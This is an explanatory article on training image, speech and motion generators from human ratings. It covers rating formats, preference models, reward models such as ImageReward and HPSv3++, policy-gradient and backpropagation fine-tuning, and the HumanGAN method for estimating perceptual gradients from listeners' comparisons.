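# Training generative models on noisy human ratings: reward models and direct feedback

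## What does it mean to train a generator on human ratings?

Generative models produce images, speech, text and other media. Most are trained until their outputs resemble a collection of real examples. When a model is trained on human ratings, people score its outputs or compare them with something else, and training adjusts the model so that people rate later outputs more highly. Developers use this method when nobody can write a formula for the quality they want to improve, such as how natural a voice sounds, how well a picture suits its caption, or how good a summary is.

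One of the smallest examples is *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019), in which a network synthesises the Japanese vowel /a/. The researchers started from recordings of 199 women and reduced the vowel's spectrum (513 numbers for every 5 milliseconds of sound) to the two features that varied most between speakers. Their network takes in two random numbers and outputs values for these two features. A vocoder, software that turns such features back into sound, then produces one second of speech. Crowdworkers rated its naturalness from 1 to 5.

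The network is the *generator*, which reinforcement learning researchers call a *policy*. The crowdworkers are the *raters*, and their answers are *perceptual ratings*, judgements of how an output looks or sounds. Speech researchers usually average many raters' scores into a *mean opinion score*.

### Rating formats

Rating formats differ in how much information a single answer can carry. The table gives the maximum for each format in bits, where one bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

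| Format | What the rater does | Most that one answer can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point score | gives one output a whole number from 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Slider | sets a mark between two ends | 6.6 bits, if the slider has 100 positions |
| Pair comparison | picks the better of two outputs | 1 bit |
| Ranking of four | puts four outputs in order | 4.6 bits (the order settles six pairs) |
| Thumbs up or down | accepts or rejects one output | 1 bit |

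People give less information than a rating format can hold, so a slider isn't necessarily the best choice, even though these figures favour it. *HumanDiffusion* (Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues, 2023) used one, running from 0 to 1, for the same vowel. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested typed numbers against comparisons on seven tasks, such as judging the pitch of piano notes and guessing ages from photographs, with 100 people on each. Those who only said which of two items had more of the quantity finished sooner on every task (a median of 66 seconds against 134 for the piano notes). They also made fewer mistakes than the researchers found when they turned the typed numbers into comparisons. So a comparison is apparently more than a score with most of the information removed. It also cancels a rater's habit of marking everything high or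 low. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers struggled to give consistent absolute numbers for pieces of text. The researchers instead asked them to pick the best of four, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more candidates.

A comparison loses the strength of the preference. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give the example of two improvements to a chatbot's answers, one that removes an obvious spelling mistake and one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so both go into the data as the same kind of win. Scores keep some of the difference, but less than they seem to, since, as Whitfill and Slocum also point out, an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. A compromise between comparisons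 and scores is a graded comparison, which Fujii and colleagues used to train their generator. Their listeners heard two vowels and marked on a 5-point scale which was more natural and how clearly, with 3 for a tie.

Thumbs up or down is the cheapest format, and a company can often collect it from ordinary use of a product. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes a drawback, which is that the rater sees each output alone, so two outputs of similar quality tend to get the same thumb. But a thumb, like a score, rates an output against a standard outside the set on offer. Comparisons and rankings only order the outputs within the set, so one of four vowels will come first even if all four sound dreadful.

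### A hidden score plus random error

To learn from such answers, a training method needs an assumption about how raters produce them. The standard assumption is that every output $x$ has a hidden score $s(x)$, and that a rater perceives this score plus a random error. The rater reports this noisy value when asked for a number, and picks the output with the higher noisy value at that moment when asked to compare two outputs.

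The choice of error distribution fixes how often the better output wins. L. L. Thurstone's model, from the 1920s, uses normally distributed errors. If the difference between the two errors has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s(A)-s(B)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model, which most current work uses, replaces the normal curve with the logistic function:

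$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}.$$

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) explains that this second formula follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.

Suppose one vowel has a hidden score of 3 and another has a hidden score of 2. The gap is 1, so under Bradley–Terry a listener prefers the first vowel with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%. The probability is 88% for a gap of 2 and 50% for no gap. Thurstone's formula with $\sigma = 1.7$ gives 72% and 88% for gaps of 1 and 2, so the choice between the models rarely matters much in this range.

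We can also run the calculation backwards. If 73 out of 100 listeners prefer A, the implied gap is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or nearly 1. This works only because listeners make random errors, and how often they pick the worse vowel depends on how far apart the two vowels are. Real datasets typically hold one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum observe, so a learner has to pool evidence across many different pairs. The level of the scores stays unknown, because adding 10 to every hidden score leaves every probability the same.

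The error term can be read in two ways. Zhang and Ying describe it as each person's private taste, added to a value that everybody shares. It could equally be the variation in a single listener's judgment from one hearing to the next. The formulas are the same under both readings, but an average over listeners means something different in each.

### The objective and the missing derivative

With a hidden score in hand, the goal is easy to state. Let $G_\theta$ be the generator with parameters $\theta$, and let $z$ be the random numbers that go into it. Training should find the parameters that maximise the expected human score of the outputs:

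$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,s(G_\theta(z))\,\big].$$

Neural networks learn by gradient: one works out how a small change in each parameter would change the objective, and then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that helps. By the chain rule, for an output $x = G_\theta(z)$,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}.$$

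For the vowel, $\partial x/\partial\theta$ describes how the two features would change if one of the generator's few dozen weights changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network, computes it exactly. The other factor, $\partial s/\partial x$, describes how the naturalness score would change if either feature increased slightly. Nobody can compute this factor, because a listener gives only a score, not its derivative. An ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids the problem because its scores come from a second network, a discriminator trained to tell real examples from generated ones, which backpropagation can also differentiate.

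Text is made of discrete words, so it can't be changed by the tiny amounts that differentiation requires. Reinforcement learning gets round this by sampling outputs and raising the probability of those that score well, which requires the scores but not their derivatives. People could in principle supply the scores, but not in the quantity required. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled outputs per run, while their largest human dataset held about 60,000 judgements. The shortage for text is therefore of scores, rather than of gradients as it is for sound and images. Three approaches address one or both of these shortages.

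A *reward model* is a second network that learns from a set of ratings to predict the score or preference a rater would give. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network approximating human preference is differentiable, while the preference itself is not. The reward model can also score millions of outputs, a task that would tire human raters. The drawback is that the generator now trains against an approximation of the raters, which may be wrong about kinds of output the ratings never covered.

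Another option is to keep the human raters and estimate the missing derivative from their answers. Fujii and colleagues played listeners two slightly altered versions of a vowel, asked which was more natural and by how much, repeated this with other random alterations, and averaged the alterations weighted by the answers. The result approximates the *perceptual gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the output would most raise its human score. Methods that estimate a gradient only from values or comparisons at perturbed points are called *zeroth-order* methods. Zhang and Ying also use this approach, but they perturb the generator's parameters rather than its outputs, and have people compare what the original and altered generators produce. Both methods need new human answers at every training step.

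A *preference loss* does not use a score. It takes pairs of outputs in which a rater preferred one, and adjusts the generator to make the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known case is direct preference optimization (DPO), which eliminates the hidden score by combining the Bradley–Terry model with a formula for the ideal generator. The generator must assign probabilities to outputs. Language models can do this exactly, but the diffusion models behind most image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many steps, can only approximate it. Preference losses and perturbation methods are both forms of *direct feedback*, which uses human judgements to update the generator without a separately trained reward model.

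### The reference model and the KL penalty

Few developers maximise the score alone. They usually keep a frozen copy of the generator from before the rating stage, the *reference model*, and charge the new generator for moving away from it. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the generator's distribution over outputs, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, and $r$ for the score that training uses, the objective becomes

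$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the generator concentrates on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

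Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied and keeps the generator in the region where the reward model's predictions are still valid. In some of their tasks, labellers judged only the style of a passage, but the goal also included coherence and topic, which the reference model had already learned and the penalty preserved. The penalty also kept outputs more varied in *AR-GRPO* (2025), an experiment with reinforcement learning on an image generator. Removing it raised some measures of image quality but lowered recall, a measure of how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, from 0.40 to 0.32.

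The penalised objective has an exact solution, and DPO relies on it:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The ideal generator is thus the reference model with its outputs reweighted. If $r$ is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 otherwise, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before, or about 7.4 times for $\beta = 0.5$. An output that the reference model never produces stays at probability zero. *GARDO* (2025) criticises the penalty for holding the generator near what the reference model could already do and discouraging it from finding anything new.

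Actual training runs follow the formula only loosely. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning under a small KL penalty. The reward came from an automatic checker of image content, so the training involved no noise from human raters. Reweighting by a fixed factor would multiply the odds of a correct image by a similar amount for every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied widely between prompts, and sampling noise could not explain 69% of that variation.

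### What people accept and what real data contain

A generator that imitates real data perfectly may not be the one that people rate highest, and it may also miss much that they would accept. Before training anything on ratings, Fujii and colleagues checked this for the vowel. They divided the two-feature space into a grid, synthesised a vowel for each cell, and had at least five listeners score each one. The area that listeners found natural extended well beyond the area covered by the real speakers. People will hear a processed voice as human even if no human sounds like that. Ueda and colleagues call this wider range the *human-acceptable distribution*, and define it as the naturalness $D(x)$, on a scale from 0 to 1, divided by a constant so that the total probability is 1.

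More real recordings would not help a generator to cover that range. Maximising the expected score alone would not help either, because the generator that does so produces the single best-rated vowel every time. Ueda and colleagues warn of this collapse. The formula for the penalised optimum suggests one way to avoid it. If the reward is $\log D(x)$, the reference model spreads its outputs evenly over the feature space, and $\beta = 1$, then the ideal generator has probabilities proportional to $D(x)$, which is the human-acceptable distribution. Whether a generator produces only the best-rated vowel or the full range of acceptable ones therefore depends on the objective as well as on the listeners.

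### Two assumptions about raters

All of this rests on two assumptions. The first is that rating errors are random, so they average out over repeated ratings. If a single listener is typically off by one point, the mean of 25 independent listeners is typically off by a fifth of a point, and accuracy is limited only by how many ratings the developer can pay for. The second is that the ratings all measure one fixed score $s(x)$, which is the same for every rater, in every context, and at every stage of the generator's training.

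Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, say this picture is a fair approximation when raters agree on what they are evaluating, their views are stable, and the interface does not distort their answers. They think many judgements of clear differences in quality plausibly meet these conditions. But they also describe a failure that repeating the ratings would not expose. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", each will answer consistently, but they will be measuring different things. Context could cause a similar problem with the vowel. If listeners score an /a/ higher after five robotic voices than after five human ones, a thousand listeners who hear the same sequence will produce a very precise average, but a different sequence would have produced a different average.

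## How does a reward model turn ratings into a training signal?

A reward model allows developers to collect all their human ratings before they train the generator, which then learns from the model's predictions without anyone looking or listening. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, went through the whole procedure for pictures:

1. They took 10,000 prompts that real users had typed into an image generator, with four to nine images for each.
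2. Annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. After two months the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yield 136,892 pairs of a better and a worse image.
3. The team fitted a network, also called ImageReward, to these pairs.
4. They fine-tuned an image generator to raise the scores that ImageReward gave its pictures.

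### Fitting the reward model

Write $r_\phi(x)$ for the score that a network with parameters $\phi$ gives to output $x$. (For pictures, the network also takes in the prompt.) If a rater preferred $x_w$ to $x_l$, the usual loss is the pairwise logistic loss,

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_w) - r_\phi(x_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The $\sigma$ term is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers $x_w$, so the loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the rater's actual choice.

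Take the synthetic vowel with its two features, and the simplest possible reward model, $r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with current weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Vowel A has features (1, 2), vowel B has features (2, 1), and a listener prefers A. One gradient step goes as follows:

- The model scores A at 0.9 and B at 1.2, which is the wrong order. The gap is −0.3, so the model gives the listener's answer a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85.
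- The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − 0.43), or −0.57.
- Raising $w_1$ by one unit lowers the gap by 1, and raising $w_2$ by one unit raises it by 1, because A's features minus B's are (−1, 1). The gradient is therefore (0.57, −0.57).
- A step of size 0.5 against the gradient moves the weights to 0.21 and 0.49.
- A now scores 1.19 and B scores 0.91. The probability of the listener's answer has risen to 57% and the loss has fallen to 0.57.

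Real reward models can have billions of weights, and they average the gradient over many comparisons, but the arithmetic is the same. The factor of 0.57 is the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, so a comparison it already predicts correctly with 99% confidence barely changes the weights. If 100 listeners compare these two vowels and 73 choose A, the updates in the two directions cancel when the reward gap is about 1, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies.

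A ranking of $k$ images gives up to $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so nine ranked images give up to 36. Both images in a pair share a prompt. Adding a constant to every score under one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the data don't determine whether a good picture of a dog should score higher than a good picture of a castle.

When raters give numbers instead, the network can learn by regression. If $y$ is the mean opinion score of a clip, the simplest loss is the squared error,

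$$L(\phi) = \big(r_\phi(x) - y\big)^2.$$

Suppose listeners gave a clip an average rating of 3.8 and the network predicts 3.2. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2 × (3.2 − 3.8) = −1.2, so the training step raises the prediction. Speech researchers call such a network a mean opinion score (MOS) predictor. Its scores indicate an absolute level of quality, which comparisons don't, but they also reflect how harsh or generous the raters were that day. The LAION aesthetics predictor does the same for images. It is a linear model on top of features from CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, and was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used it as a reward.

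Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. ImageReward started from BLIP, a network already trained on images and captions, and it still overfitted quickly until Xu and colleagues froze some of its layers. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons only from 63.1% to 65.1%. The higher figure roughly matches how often the annotators agreed with one another, which was on about 65% of pairs.

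### Training on the score alone

Once the reward model exists, the generator can learn from it in two ways. Policy gradient methods use only its score. They rest on an identity that moves the derivative from the reward to the generator's own probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

In practice, each update makes the sampled outputs more probable in proportion to their scores. Adding a constant to all the scores does not change this gradient on average, so it doesn't matter that a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed level. (The constant does affect how noisy the estimate is, which is why many implementations subtract an average score first.)

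Diffusion models make this harder, because nobody can compute the probability of a finished image exactly. Black and colleagues got round the problem with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step the generator has a prompt, a step number and a noisy image $x_t$. Its decision is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, which it draws from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes. The probability of one such step is easy to calculate. The reward arrives only after the last step, and the gradient becomes

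$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\right].$$

Each draw differs slightly from the mean by chance. The update shifts the mean at every step towards the draw if the finished image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below. Every step gets the same credit, although perhaps only a few made the image good, so it takes many images for the useful part of the signal to emerge.

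The advantage is that any number can serve as the reward. Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three tasks: making images with small JPEG files, making images with large JPEG files, and scoring well on the aesthetics predictor. They compared DDPO with a simpler method that repeats ordinary diffusion training on the generator's own images, giving more weight to those with high rewards. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three tasks.

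Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, used the same gradient with ImageReward as the reward, and added a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two distributions of finished images is as hard to compute as the probabilities themselves, so they penalised the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, which they proved is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images. They compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of images from the original generator, weighted by reward. That method can only imitate the best of what the generator already produces, while DPOK scores new images as the generator changes. They report that DPOK generally did better on both image quality and match to the prompt.

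Policy gradients can still use a lot of memory because the sum runs over every denoising step. For this reason, the DDPO experiments in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked gradients through at most two steps.

### Differentiating through the reward model

The other way is to use the reward model's gradient. Backpropagation can compute $\partial r_\phi/\partial x$, which stands in for the factor $\partial s/\partial x$ that human raters cannot supply. This signal is far richer than the single number a policy gradient gets from each image. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the derivative has nearly 800,000 components, one for each colour value.

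The length of the denoising process again causes the difficulty. Generating an image may take 50 passes through the same network, and the derivative has to be passed back through all of them. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients partly because they expected backpropagating through every pass to need too much memory and be numerically unstable. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can work. Its method, DRaFT, saves memory by recomputing intermediate values when needed and by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole generator.

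Clark and colleagues also found that they didn't need to calculate gradients through every step. Gradients grew as they passed through more steps, and training went better when the researchers cut them off early. Using only the last of the 50 steps gave the best reward for the computing time. The researchers confirmed that this also changed what the model did at earlier steps, since the same weights serve every step.

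Xu and colleagues had already published a related method, reward feedback learning (ReFL). It runs the denoising without gradients up to a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40, then predicts the finished image in one jump. The reward model scores this prediction, and the gradient passes back only through this jump. The researchers chose late steps because ImageReward scored all predictions from the first 15 steps badly, and its scores separated good images from poor ones only after about the 30th. To prevent overfitting, they alternated the reward updates with ordinary training on images and captions.

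Xu and colleagues write that training was very unstable, with bad results, when they kept only the gradient of the final step, but Clark and colleagues found that this choice slightly outperformed ReFL. Their training set-ups differed in several ways, and the papers don't establish which difference mattered. A third method, AlignProp, cuts the gradient off at a random point. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), which introduced it, reports that backpropagating through every step made the generator collapse, so there is at least agreement that the full gradient is a poor choice.

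Backpropagation is much faster where it is possible. With the aesthetics predictor as the reward and the names of 45 common animals as prompts, Clark and colleagues' best version of DRaFT raised scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO and about twice as fast as ReFL. The test covered only one reward and a narrow set of prompts, so these ratios may not carry over to other tasks.

Backpropagation needs a differentiable reward, so Clark and colleagues had to build a differentiable version of JPEG compression to train on file size. It also relies on the reward model's gradient as well as its scores. A model can rank most pairs of images correctly and still be wrong about which small change would improve a given image, because raters never labelled the effects of such changes. Policy gradients need only scores that are right on average for the images the generator makes, but they require many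 more images.

### From ImageReward to HPSv3++

Christiano and colleagues used the two-stage recipe to train simulated robots in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to text two years later. In 2023, Xu and colleagues introduced ImageReward, which they call the first general-purpose reward model for images made from text. Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of users' choices between generated images, came out the same year and was used to train a reward model called PickScore.

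The Human Preference Score (HPS) line also began in 2023. Its first two versions adapted CLIP, each to a new set of human preferences that covered more image generators. HPSv3 (2025) replaced CLIP with a larger model that processes both images and text, trained on 285,000 pairs. The latest version, described in *HPSv3++* (2026), adds about 212,000 more pairs.

The researchers needed new labels because HPSv3 had learned mostly from the output of older generators. They wrote or collected about 185,000 prompts and had Qwen-Image, a recent generator, make six images for each. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how faithfully the images followed the prompt and once for how good they looked. If the six were indistinguishable on one criterion, the researchers discarded the group for that criterion. Otherwise, the best and worst images became one training pair.

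This design wastes some information. Picking the best and the worst of six images settles nine of the fifteen possible pairs, and the researchers kept only one. That pair is probably the most reliable of the nine, since it has the largest difference in quality. But the training data then contain few close calls, and no ties as direct evidence that some gaps are near zero. The design does well to compare images from the same generator, as the reward model must do during training, whereas many earlier datasets pair images from different generators.

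The annotators produced about 309,000 pairs, and cleaning removed nearly a third of them. In the automatic part of the cleaning, the researchers dropped a pair if both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model disagreed with the annotator. The test pairs come from the same cleaned dataset, so they include no cases where the annotator disagreed with both models. Accuracy on them is therefore likely to look somewhat better than it would on raw human answers.

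Training had two stages. In the first, the reward model trained on the new pairs with the pairwise logistic loss, and a correction removed any part of a gradient that conflicted with the older HPSv3 data. This stage took about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors. In the second, the model also learned from unlabelled images by weak and strong generators, and from images made at different points in reinforcement learning. It received two extra inputs, an estimate of the generator's ability and a number for how far the generator's training had progressed.

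| Test set | HPSv3 | After stage 1 | HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 (the HPSv3 dataset) | 76.9% | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| New pairs, looks | 74.5% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| New pairs, following the prompt | 73.3% | 79.8% | 88.1% |

The table shows how often each version picked the image that people preferred. Most of the improvement came from the second stage, even though that stage added no new human labels. One of its losses ranks images from different generators against one another, which may help on HPDv3 simply because better generators usually win there. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also rose on the new pairs, where both images come from Qwen-Image. HPSv3++ was slightly less accurate than HPSv3 on the older ImageReward (66.0% against 66.8%) and PickScore (70.5% against 72.2%) test sets.

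A reward model is only useful if training against it improves the generator. *HPSv3++* trained Qwen-Image twice with the same reinforcement learning settings, once against each reward model, and showed 12 people the results for 100 prompts. These raters preferred the image from the HPSv3++ run 77.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the new reward model is better than the other, but it doesn't show how much either run improved on the original generator. The paper also reports that the settings were fairly aggressive, and that the visual differences were harder to see under gentler ones.

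### Video, movement and sound

Reward models for other media use the same method with less data. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) applies it to animated human figures. Annotators watched four clips of 60 frames each and picked the most natural, or answered "all good" or "all bad". They gave one of these two answers to only 418 of 18,260 questions, and the researchers left those out. The remaining answers gave 52,563 pairs for training a reward model called MotionCritic. The researchers then used MotionCritic to improve a motion generator with a version of ReFL, which took a small number of updates. However, leaving out "all bad" removed the only answer annotators could use to report that none of the four clips was good enough.

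More recent work tries to cover several media with one model. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assembled 317,000 pairs and trained one reward model on them with the pairwise logistic loss. The model also takes a written criterion as input, so its scores for the same two images can change with what the user cares about. For about 69,000 of the pairs, the language model GPT-4o, rather than a person, wrote the criterion and decided which output met it better. Only about 12,000 of the 317,000 pairs concern generated video, and none concern generated sound.

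Jin and colleagues included sound in their test set, where three annotators judged pairs of clips generated from written descriptions. Existing models did poorly on this task, as they did on 3D objects and image editing. For speech, a mean opinion score (MOS) predictor is the obvious reward, because the scores it needs are routinely collected. Researchers can then train the generator with a policy gradient, which treats the predicted score as a plain number, or backpropagate through the predictor if every stage from the generator to the sound is differentiable. Music has no equally standard rating, and "good" covers more qualities in music than in a voice reading a sentence.

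### Reusing the labels

The main advantage of a reward model is that, once trained on a limited set of human labels, it can score any number of new outputs. Black and colleagues' DDPO needed about 50,000 scored images to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4 on the 45 animal prompts. Four such runs would need more scores than the 176,000 human ratings used to train the aesthetics predictor. The Qwen-Image runs used 15,486 prompts with eight images for each, so a single pass through the prompts required almost 124,000 scores. Later projects can also reuse the labels through existing reward models. Fan and colleagues used ImageReward as a reward, and Clark and colleagues used the aesthetics predictor, PickScore and HPSv2. Neither group collected new preferences to build a reward.

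All of this depends on the reward model being right about outputs that no rater saw. The held-out tests are encouraging, but they mostly use images much like those in the training data, while optimisation moves the generator's outputs away from those images. For example, the aesthetics predictor's highest-rated training images were mostly artworks, and when Black and colleagues trained against it, their generator switched from naturalistic pictures of animals to artistic drawings. Some people may prefer the drawings, but nobody had asked raters whether a prompt that names an animal calls for one. Clark and colleagues found that their images improved at first, then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures.

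HPSv3 also had trouble with images from Qwen-Image, a generator missing from its data. Its scores for several images of one prompt had a standard deviation of 2.79 for Qwen-Image, compared with 3.53 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. After the first stage of training on the new labels, the figure for Qwen-Image doubled to 5.63, while the one for Stable Diffusion barely changed. Accuracy at judging how well images followed the prompt also rose, which a wider spread alone would not show. Labels can therefore support any number of queries, but they become outdated as generators improve, and training HPSv3's successor took 212,000 new pairs only a year later.

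## How can a gradient be estimated from human scores?

A reward model learns from labels that people gave earlier, often for another generator's outputs. The alternative is to ask people about the generator's current outputs in a way that reveals which small change would improve them. Fujii and colleagues did this with their vowel generator and called the method HumanGAN, because listeners replace the discriminator network of an ordinary GAN.

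### One HumanGAN update

Write $D(x)$ for the naturalness, from 0 to 1, that listeners would give to a vowel with features $x$. Training tries to raise the sum of $D(x)$ over the generator's vowels. One update goes as follows:

1. The generator turns $N$ sets of random numbers into $N$ vowels.
2. For each vowel $x$, a program draws a random perturbation $\delta$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature. The vocoder then synthesises two altered vowels, $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$.
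3. A listener hears both and marks on a 5-point scale which is more natural. The marks count as 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, with positive numbers in favour of $x+\delta$. The answer $a$ stands for the difference $D(x+\delta)-D(x-\delta)$.
4. Listeners answer for $R$ different perturbations of each vowel.
5. The program multiplies each perturbation by its answer and averages the results, which gives an estimate of the perceptual gradient at $x$.
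6. Backpropagation carries the estimate back through the generator, and every weight moves a little in the direction that should raise naturalness.

In its standard form, the estimate in step 5 is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r\,\delta_r .$$

Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and a vowel gets two perturbations, (1, 0) and (0.5, −1). The listener answers +0.5 to the first, so the version with more of the first feature sounded somewhat more natural. The listener answers −0.5 to the second, preferring the version with the perturbation subtracted, which has less of the first feature and more of the second. The weighted perturbations are (0.5, 0) and (−0.25, 0.5), which add up to (0.25, 0.5). Dividing by 2 × 1 × 2 gives an estimate of (0.0625, 0.125). Raising either feature should make the vowel sound more natural, and raising the second should help twice as much.

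If raising a generator weight by one unit would change this vowel's features by (0.4, −0.1), then by the chain rule naturalness would change by 0.4 × 0.0625 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125, so the update raises the weight slightly. In the real experiment, the program summed such terms over all the vowels and multiplied the sum by a learning rate of 0.0015.

The HumanGAN paper prints $2\sigma R$ in the denominator instead of $2\sigma^2 R$. The two are equal at $\sigma = 1$, the value used in its experiment. For any other value, the printed version would scale the estimate by $\sigma$ without changing its direction.

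### Why the weighted average points uphill

If the perturbation is small, naturalness changes almost linearly between the two altered vowels, so the answer should be about $2\,\delta\cdot g$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiply this by the first component of $\delta$:

$$a\,\delta_1 \approx 2\,\delta_1^2\,g_1 + 2\,\delta_1\delta_2\,g_2 .$$

Over many random perturbations, $\delta_1^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, and $\delta_1\delta_2$ averages zero because the two components are independent. This leaves $2\sigma^2 g_1$, which is why the estimate has $2\sigma^2$ in its denominator. The same holds for the second feature.

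The averages need many perturbations to converge. In the worked case, a linear naturalness function with gradient (0.25, 0.375) would have produced those two answers. The estimate of (0.0625, 0.125) has roughly the right direction but less than a third of the right length. The number of answers needed for a usable estimate depends on the number of features and on how inconsistent listeners are.

The method belongs to a family called *evolution strategies*, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced in the 1960s and 1970s. The early versions tried out a batch of candidate solutions, kept the best, and altered them at random to make the next batch. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, replaced the batch with a probability distribution over candidates and moved the distribution towards higher expected quality. For a normal distribution centred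 on $x$, the gradient of the expected quality is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)\,\delta\big].$$

This equation holds exactly for any $\sigma$, even if $D$ is not smooth. But the left side is the gradient of a blurred version of $D$, averaged over the neighbourhood that the perturbations cover. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe their objective as a Gaussian blur of the original. They also perturb in opposite pairs, as HumanGAN does, to make the estimate less variable. Their formula has $1/\sigma$ instead of $1/\sigma^2$ because they draw perturbations with standard deviation 1 and then multiply them by $\sigma$. Mixing the two conventions would produce the denominator that HumanGAN prints.

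"Natural" refers to a correction that measures each step by how much it changes the distribution rather than how far it moves the distribution's parameters. This correction matters when the algorithm also adjusts $\sigma$. HumanGAN keeps $\sigma$ fixed, and *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) notes that the natural gradient then coincides with the ordinary one.

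HumanGAN is closely related to reinforcement learning. Policy gradient methods use the identity behind the last equation to train a generator on a reward model's score. If a generator adds normal noise to each vowel before playing it, and a listener supplies the reward, the policy gradient is HumanGAN's update, apart from the pairing of opposite perturbations. In practice, HumanGAN differs because a person has to answer every query. Salimans and colleagues could use an inefficient estimator because a simulator did the scoring. On most of their Atari games, they needed between 3 and 10 times as much data as a standard reinforcement learning method to match its final performance.

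### The vowel experiment

Fujii and colleagues ran a small experiment. They scaled the two features to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the 199 real speakers, and copied everything else about the sound from the speaker closest to the average. The generator had two hidden layers of four units each, with 42 weights and biases. It produced 100 vowels from random inputs that were fixed throughout training. They perturbed each vowel 5 times per update for 4 updates, so listeners answered 2,000 questions.

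The researchers had earlier mapped the acceptable vowels using ratings from 96 listeners. Over the four updates, the 100 vowels moved from poorly rated areas of this map to better rated ones. The researchers also fed the generator new random inputs and had listeners rate the resulting vowels from 1 to 5. Average naturalness rose for these vowels too, so the improvement was not limited to the 100 that listeners had helped to adjust. The paper presents the ratings as box plots and does not state how large the rise was.

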